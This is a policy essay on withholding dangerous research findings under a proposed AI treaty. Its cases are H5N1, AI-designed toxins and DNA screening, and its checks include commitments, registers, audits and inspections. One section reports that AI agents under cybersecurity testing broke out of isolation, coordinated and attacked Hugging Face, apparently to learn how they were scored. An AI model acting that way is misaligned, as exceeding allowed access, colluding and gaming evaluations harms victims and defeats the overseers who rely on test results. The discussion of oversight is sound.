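It is hard to tell how much the missing system influenced the vote. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, said the government had found that it "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency would take on the job. But the board had also seen new evidence, some of it classified. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing that paper, blamed the result on a flawed review. The Scientist covered his complaint to the NIH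 in *Flu Review Criticized*.

The government accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and its editors announced that they would not consider redacting key details or restricting readers in future. *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, after Dutch export controls had delayed it. The board's majority and minority both still urged the government to build a controlled-access system for later cases.

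A treaty authority could avoid two of these problems by setting up the access system before anyone needs it and making limited sharing lawful. MIRI's draft does not set up such a system, and it bans sharing Banned Research even with vetted readers.

### Toxic molecules and DNA screening

Two later studies also published a warning and withheld the details. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. The company's model normally avoids molecules it predicts will be poisonous. For a Swiss conference on weapons risks, the team made the model seek them instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and others it predicted would be more toxic.

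The team published the idea and the number of molecules, but the company kept the list. No outside body reviews requests to see it. The warning reached policymakers, who needed little more than the claim. But the central idea can be stated in one sentence, so withholding the list kept only the model's specific suggestions secret. Without the list, readers also could not judge how many of the predictions were right. The team made none of the molecules, and testing them could have conflicted with the Chemical Weapons Convention, a problem the International AI Safety Report warns of.

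Microsoft's study had a stronger arrangement. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism or toxin. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software missed many of them. Before publishing, they had worked privately with its makers to repair it. The repaired software caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team worked on computers and made none of the toxins.

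The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code under managed access. Applicants tell it who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material and keep it confidential. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Material that stops being dangerous can be released, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work.

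| Case | Made public | Withheld | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1, first recommendation | General conclusions | Methods and details of the altered viruses | Nobody took the job |
| Drug-discovery model | The idea and the number of molecules | The list of molecules | The company |
| DNA screening | The weakness and the results of the repairs | Sensitive data and code | An expert committee at IBBIS |

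The repairs are good evidence that private sharing can help defenders before publication. They provide less evidence about the access scheme at IBBIS, which began afterwards and has a short record. To judge the scheme, outsiders would need to know how many applicants it refuses, how long honest ones wait and whether anything leaks.

Microsoft's team also had an easier problem than the flu researchers, because only a handful of firms make screening software and the team could find and contact the people who needed the details. The flu researchers would have had to reach laboratories in dozens of countries. A screening firm's only legitimate use for a disguised toxin is to block it, but an AI developer that asked the institute for help with its detector could profit directly from the training method. The institute would do better to give developers the detector and show the full analysis only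 to people who don't train large models, such as auditors or university researchers, and only if the authority permits it.

### What defenders receive instead

Researchers who withhold a dangerous tool could still tell people how to protect themselves from it. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that break into computer systems on their own, and recorded what each reported about ethics and safety. Thirty-one (57%) acknowledged that someone could misuse the work, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

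Half the papers released their code or their attack instructions, and half did not.

| | Released (27 papers) | Withheld (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged possible misuse | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Reported a concrete measure | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Reported any measure, including general security advice | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

All four concrete measures in the withheld group consisted of withholding material. So at most seven of those 27 papers gave defenders any advice, and none of the advice was specific to AI attackers.

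Most of these authors may not have withheld their code deliberately. Only four of the 27 papers cited security or offered restricted access. The other 23 didn't mention whether the code was available, perhaps because nobody had got round to releasing it. The groups are also small enough that chance could explain the difference between 11 and 7. The survey records only what authors reported, so it would miss a private warning to a software company.

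Still, the results give little support to the idea that authors who withhold a tool compensate by helping defenders. A treaty authority could require that help as a condition of partial publication. The institute would have to supply something usable, such as a detector fitted to each major developer's current model, before the authority agreed to keep the analysis secret.

### How readers rebuild the missing part

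A partial paper can help a rival by narrowing the search. Suppose a laboratory has N ideas for cheaper training, one of which is the institute's method. If it tests one a week in random order, it will find the method after an average of

(N + 1) ÷ 2 weeks

If a rival has 200 ideas to test and each test takes a week, it will need about 100 weeks on average, or nearly two years, to find the one that works. If the institute's paper accidentally reveals that the saving comes from the choice of training data, and only 20 of the ideas concern data, the average falls to 10.5 weeks. The institute would have shortened the rival's search by about 90 weeks without publishing any part of the method.

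The WHO meeting's point about familiar methods applies here too. Redaction protects a result best when the missing step is new, because a competent reader would try a familiar one anyway. But if experts could easily fill the gaps in the flu papers, so could the laboratories monitoring the virus, and redaction would have delayed their work more than it kept knowledge from them. It might also have stopped less skilled readers from making the virus.

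The institute could test its redactions before publishing by giving the edited paper to a capable team that had never seen the original and asking the team to recover the method. If the team succeeded within a month, the redaction would offer very little protection. The institute could conclude less from a failure, since a larger team might succeed. Under a treaty, the authority would have to license this test, because the team would be searching for a banned method.

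### What a headline gives away

Sometimes the claim alone does the damage. A rival will search for a method if

p × V > C

where p is the chance it gives that the method exists, V is what the method would be worth and C is the cost of the search. Suppose V is 100 and C is 10. A rival that puts p at 5% expects to gain 5 and doesn't bother. If a respected institute announces a fivefold saving and p rises to 80%, the rival expects to gain 80 and starts work.

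In the H5N1 case, the board deliberately accepted this drawback because the claim also served as a warning, and governments could not prepare for a virus they believed impossible. The institute has no such reason to announce its saving in training costs, since developers can use the detector without knowing about it and the authority can lower its thresholds after a private report. Leaving the saving out of the public paper would not be relabelling, provided the authority has the full account.

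Secrecy about what was withheld would conflict with Navaie's public log, which lists the kinds of material withheld. An entry such as "methods for reducing training computation" would reveal much of what was meant to stay secret. The authority could allow a vaguer public entry, such as "material withheld under the treaty", and keep the precise one private. Outsiders would then know that something was missing and whom to ask, but they would have to trust the authority's reasons for withholding it.

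### Who gets the details

Managed access creates a group of insiders. When the flu papers were under review, Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, called it "a very worrying idea" that only people who "qualify" might see such work, and asked who would decide (quoted in Scoop's *Bioweapons*). A committee of established scientists may more readily trust applicants from universities they know. A young researcher or a laboratory in a poorer country could wait longer for access, or never get it.

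Besides being unfair, this can weaken cooperation. Countries where H5N1 circulated had agreed to share virus samples in return for a share of the benefits from research. Gottron and Shea report a concern that some of these countries would see restricting papers as a breach of that agreement and send fewer samples. An AI treaty could face a similar complaint if American and Chinese laboratories received every restricted safety method while other members had to follow the rules but received none of the methods.

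Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to new reviewers would reduce the problem. The authority could also publish its acceptance rates by country and type of institution to make any pattern of favouritism visible. Fairness would still conflict with secrecy, because each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A fair system may therefore need to offer some applicants a supervised visit instead of a copy.

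Redaction also makes a claim harder to check. Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to repeat an experiment, but a developer who reads only the detector's error rates has to trust the institute. The institute could let vetted outsiders run the detector on their own questions, which would test the error rates without revealing the analysis behind them.

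## Checking findings that stay unpublished

The institute may have to withhold its training method for as long as the treaty lasts. Most people will then have to judge the institute without reading its analysis, so they can't check whether the finding exists, whether it is correct, or whether the institute is hiding anything else. Several mechanisms could help, though each addresses only part of this problem.

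### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets the institute prove later what it had written by a certain date. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

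With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the institute would proceed as follows:

1. It finishes its report, m, and generates a random value, r, made of 256 ones and zeros.
2. It calculates c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means placing one after the other.
3. It publishes c, usually written as 64 characters, somewhere with a date that outsiders trust, such as a newspaper or a log kept by the treaty authority.
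4. Later it gives r and m to a checker, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with c.

The random value r stops a rival from working out the finding by guessing. Suppose the institute hashed only a one-line summary that gave the saving as a percentage. A rival who guessed the wording could hash the same line with every whole number from 1 to 99 and see which one matched. With r included, the rival would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ values (about 10⁷⁷), which no computer could do.

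A match proves that the text existed when the institute published c and that nobody has changed it since. Both the public and the authority can use this check. If the institute publishes c on the day it finishes its analysis and reports to the authority a week later, the authority can confirm that nobody cut anything from the report in between.

But a commitment can't show that the finding is correct or that the institute has made no other commitments. An institute could commit to ten reports, each with a different figure for the saving, and later reveal only the one that proved right. Numbering every commitment in a single log would expose this, as long as the institute eventually had to account for each number. An honest institute can also fail the check if it loses r or saves the report in a new file format.

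If the institute expects to publish only part of a report, it can commit to each section separately. It hashes each section with its own random value, lists the resulting hashes, and publishes a hash of the list. To reveal only the detector's error rates, it gives a reader the section containing them, that section's random value and the list. The reader can then confirm that the section belonged to the original report without seeing the analysis of training.

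Someone has to repeat the work to find out whether the result is correct. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows the authority to coordinate reruns of computing jobs to check that data centres have described them accurately. The authority could rerun a sample of the institute's experiments in the same way. This would show whether the declared code produces the declared result, but it wouldn't uncover experiments the institute hadn't declared.

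### A register of withheld findings

Commitments are more useful if the authority keeps them in a register, with the reason for withholding each finding and a date for reviewing it. The register would need a public version and a private one.

| Field | Public version | Authority's version |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Number, date and hash | The report and its random value |
| Reason for withholding | "Withheld under the treaty" | Size of the saving and the models tested |
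| Readers | How many people have access | Their names |
| Next review | The date | The date and the work due by then |
| Outcome | Extended, released or withdrawn | The reviewers' full reasons |

If the register's entries are numbered consecutively, the authority can't delete one without leaving a visible gap. Anyone can see when a review date has passed without a decision. The public can't judge whether the reasons for withholding a finding are good, but an auditor with access to the private version of the register can check a sample. Suppose the register holds 40 findings, and the authority has no good reason to withhold four of them. An auditor who reads 10 at random has a 70% chance of reading at least one of the four. Reading 20 would raise the chance to 95%.

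The authority could estimate how many findings are missing from the register. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The register is like the first catch, and interviews with researchers could be the second. If the register holds 60 findings, and interviews independently turn up 20, of which 15 are already registered, then the register seems to contain about three quarters of all findings. The total would be about 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80, so about 20 would be missing from the register.

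This estimate is probably too low. An institute that keeps a finding off the register is likely to tell its staff not to mention it in interviews either, so the finding would be missing from both samples.

### Auditors, interviews and outside tests

The MIRI draft would place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations and projects that are difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research. The hypothetical deception project would fit the second description well. An auditor could follow the work as it happened and report to the Executive Council, keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The draft leaves it to the authority's Research Controls division to decide what auditors may open or copy.

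Scher and colleagues mention the American nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, as a precedent for placing inspectors in private facilities. Reactor inspectors can compare a pressure reading with a known limit, but AI auditors have to recognise new ideas, perhaps before the researchers have understood them themselves. Few people who could do that will want to spend their careers watching others do research.

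Interviews need fewer specialists on site. The draft covers people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring areas. Interviewers could ask each member of the institute's team separately when they first noticed the saving, then compare the answers with the dates on their files. The work looks manageable for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies. If each pair of interviewers saw two people a day for 220 days a year, twelve pairs could interview all of them once a year. Covering the 70,000 or so people who attend leading AI conferences would take about 160 pairs.

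The interviews would be less reliable if the researchers were afraid to speak. Under the draft, a researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. But few people will accuse their own government of hiding a method while one of its officials is listening. The draft would also require monitoring of where these researchers work, and the earlier version from If Anyone Builds It would add monitoring of their whereabouts. Some researchers might leave the field to escape the monitoring, including people safety research needs.

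Outside specialists can also test a model or a detector without joining the institute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators receive adequate time, relevant information and access to the model's internal activity, and they follow strict confidentiality rules. Someone testing the institute's detector would need that kind of access, because the detector reads a model's internal activity.

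Under the European rule, a company needn't use outside evaluators if its model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. The second exception could excuse a company that doesn't look very hard.

Evaluators also have to decide how much of their work to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends documenting the methods, the version of the system tested and the uncertainty in the results. It also recommends withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or make the evaluation less valid. Publishing the test questions, as the institute plans to do, could make its evaluation less valid because a developer could train a model on them, and the detector's results on that model would then mean little. The institute should keep some questions back for outside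 evaluators.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a finding that the institute has never registered. The MIRI draft would protect employees who report violations in good faith, along with contractors, suppliers, public officials, and family members who help or are at risk. They could report anonymously. A state that allowed retaliation against them, or unauthorised disclosure of a protected identity, would breach the treaty.

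A report from an employee gives the authority a place to look, but it isn't proof. The employee may have misunderstood the result or hold a grudge. If only six people knew about the method, the institute could probably guess who reported it. Scher and colleagues consider paying whistleblowers but note that governments might see this as paying citizens to defect on their own countries.

Commitments would make whistleblowers more credible. An employee with a copy of the report and its random value could prove to the authority that this was the text the institute had committed to, so the institute couldn't dismiss it as a forgery. But a thief selling the same files to a rival could offer the same proof. The institute should therefore store the random value separately from the report and give the authority a copy of the value.

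### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also have to protect secrets, because they enter factories whose owners have commercial secrets. An annex to the convention requires the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, to request only the minimum information it needs. Member states can mark what they submit as confidential, and the OPCW limits which of its staff may read it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, and a commission handles disputes over breaches. The OPCW can publish general information about how the convention is working, but it usually needs a country's consent to publish details about that country.

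Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The host country may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing it has hidden violates the convention.

The MIRI draft adopts the convention's challenge inspection but makes it easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the draft, its own Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Even under the convention's stronger rule, no member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years.

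Chemical inspection rules are also poorly suited to research. Under the draft, a country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Those searches might catch a lorry full of chips, but not someone who sends the files elsewhere and erases the originals. If the host could log off its computers, as the convention allows, inspectors might see nothing relevant.

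The convention's limit on chemical analysis would be more useful to copy. A laboratory instrument can report whether a banned chemical is present without revealing the rest of a company's recipe. Similarly, the authority could use software that compares an institute's training code with the list of approved techniques and reports only whether everything matches. Inspectors would learn whether the institute had used an unlisted method, but not how it worked. The software would have to recognise disguised techniques, and nobody has shown that it could do this reliably.

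### Originator control

Inspectors and reviewers can only check files they are allowed to read. Originator control, the rule that Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from intelligence agencies, could block their access. Scher and colleagues note that an agency may need the originator's permission before showing a secret even to oversight bodies.

Suppose an American agency sends the institute's method to the authority under this rule. The authority classifies it as Banned, and the institute appeals to an independent panel. The panel asks for the file, but the authority can't supply it unless the American agency agrees. If the agency has classified the method badly or is using it in secret, it could block the only people able to discover this.

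A German parliamentary inquiry into surveillance asked for lists of search terms that the NSA had supplied to German intelligence. The government refused because the United States had not consented, and instead appointed a former judge to read the lists and report to the inquiry. The Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016. The judge's report gave parliament some information, but the government had chosen the judge.

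The rule still has a purpose, since governments would share less if they expected their secrets to circulate. A treaty could keep the rule for other states and the public, but require every state to agree in advance that the appeal panel and a few named auditors may read anything the authority holds.

### The investigations of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700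 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

METR needed records of the test to count the messages and study the agents' reasoning. OpenAI ran the test, so it could presumably decide which records to provide and on what terms. The public received the counts and the conclusions. Readers can compare the separate reports, but they cannot tell whether the investigators saw everything relevant unless OpenAI releases the complete records. The conclusion about what the agents were trying to do is especially hard to check because it depends on how METR interpreted their reasoning.

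Hugging Face could check any account of the attack against its own evidence. It had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. A withheld research finding usually has no victim with separate records, so investigators of the hypothetical institute would depend on the institute's files. Commitments made before any dispute would at least show whether the institute had altered those files afterwards.

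### Openness about everything except model weights

All these checks are necessary only because the finding is secret. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed much greater openness. The proposal, by Thomas Larsen, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, is to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China can verify, according to Axios' *First look*. Companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but slowly and without racing each other in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a model learns in training, so that outsiders could check their work.

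Kokotajlo and Larsen both commented on the MIRI draft, and both plans rely on an agreement between the United States and China. But the plans would treat the institute's finding very differently. Kokotajlo's rule was about AI companies, and the last column applies it to a research institute.

| | MIRI's draft | Openness about everything except weights |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's error rates | Public, if they reveal nothing about the method | Public |
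| The training method | Reported to the authority, then Controlled or Banned | Public |
| Who can check the finding | Reviewers and auditors | Anyone with the skill and computers |
| Who learns of the saving | Officials and a few readers | Everyone, including people training in secret |

Under the openness rule, other laboratories could quickly test whether the detector worked and whether the saving held for larger models. The institute couldn't use the method privately to get ahead, and officials would have no secret register to hide mistakes in. Withholding the weights would still stop people from copying a finished model.

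The fivefold saving is a hard case for this proposal, because the method makes it easier to train a new model without anyone else's weights, even on a few chips. The authority could respond to publication by lowering its thresholds if inspectors could reliably find small clusters. Otherwise, publication would help the people the thresholds are meant to stop. Most safety findings don't reveal anything comparable, and for those, open publication provides better checks than an auditor could.

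### The Paris appeal

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, published in November 2026, falls between these two positions. It calls for "tangible and immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". In its first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods.

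The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* says the signatories would work to develop the repository, which is a weaker promise.

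The institute could put its detector's error rates in such a repository. A standard format would let readers compare them with those of other detectors and make it harder to leave out an unflattering figure. The training method would presumably count as sensitive and be left out. Neither news article names anyone who would decide what is sensitive, so a company might call a result sensitive when it was merely embarrassing.

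The appeal isn't binding. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, among the signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA complains that the appeal lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

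### Using the records to correct the rules

The authority can use records of withheld findings to see when its thresholds are too high, and also to avoid lowering them too far. Suppose the register contains one method that halves the computation needed and another that cuts it by a factor of 2.5. If their effects combined fully, they would cut it by a factor of 5, and the authority would lower its limit from 10²⁴ to 2×10²³ FLOP. But the methods may save some of the same computation. If tests showed that together they cut it only by a factor of 3, a limit of about 3.3×10²³ FLOP would be low enough.

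The MIRI draft lets the authority test models from declared training runs for this purpose. Scher and colleagues add that the authority should track new ways to elicit a model's best performance. The register should therefore include these methods, even though they may not change the cost of training.

The register would also provide the first real evidence of how often other groups rediscover withheld findings. If the authority held 30 findings for two years each, and other groups reported six of them, the rate would be about 6 ÷ 60 = 0.1 per finding per year. The true rate would be higher, because some groups would rediscover a method and not report it. Even so, a category whose findings often reappeared within months would be poorly suited to long secrecy. If most methods in another category stopped saving computation in larger models, the authority could move that category from Banned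 to Controlled.

But the authority can also use secrecy to avoid criticism. If it takes a year to lower its thresholds after receiving the institute's report, outsiders will see only the new thresholds and may praise it for acting promptly. Under the draft, the head of the authority can publish detailed information from its model tests if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A slow response would not obviously meet that condition, and the head might be responsible for the delay. An official who revealed that the authority had wrongly withheld a harmless paper might not be protected as a whistleblower either, since the mistake may not violate the treaty.

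Confidentiality rules can still allow some public scrutiny. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA has a duty to protect secrets but still publishes regular, detailed reports. An AI authority could publish how many findings it withholds, how long it takes to classify them, how many reviews are overdue and how often appeals succeed. If it handled only a few findings a year, it could combine several years' figures so that no single finding stood out.

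The authority could give institutes dated receipts for their reports, as NASA does for pilots. A receipt and the institute's commitment would together prove what the authority had known and when, even if the authority did not want to acknowledge it. The draft treaty provides for a conference of all member states three years after it takes effect and every three years after that. An independent reviewer with access to the whole register could report to that conference on whether the authority had acted on what it received.
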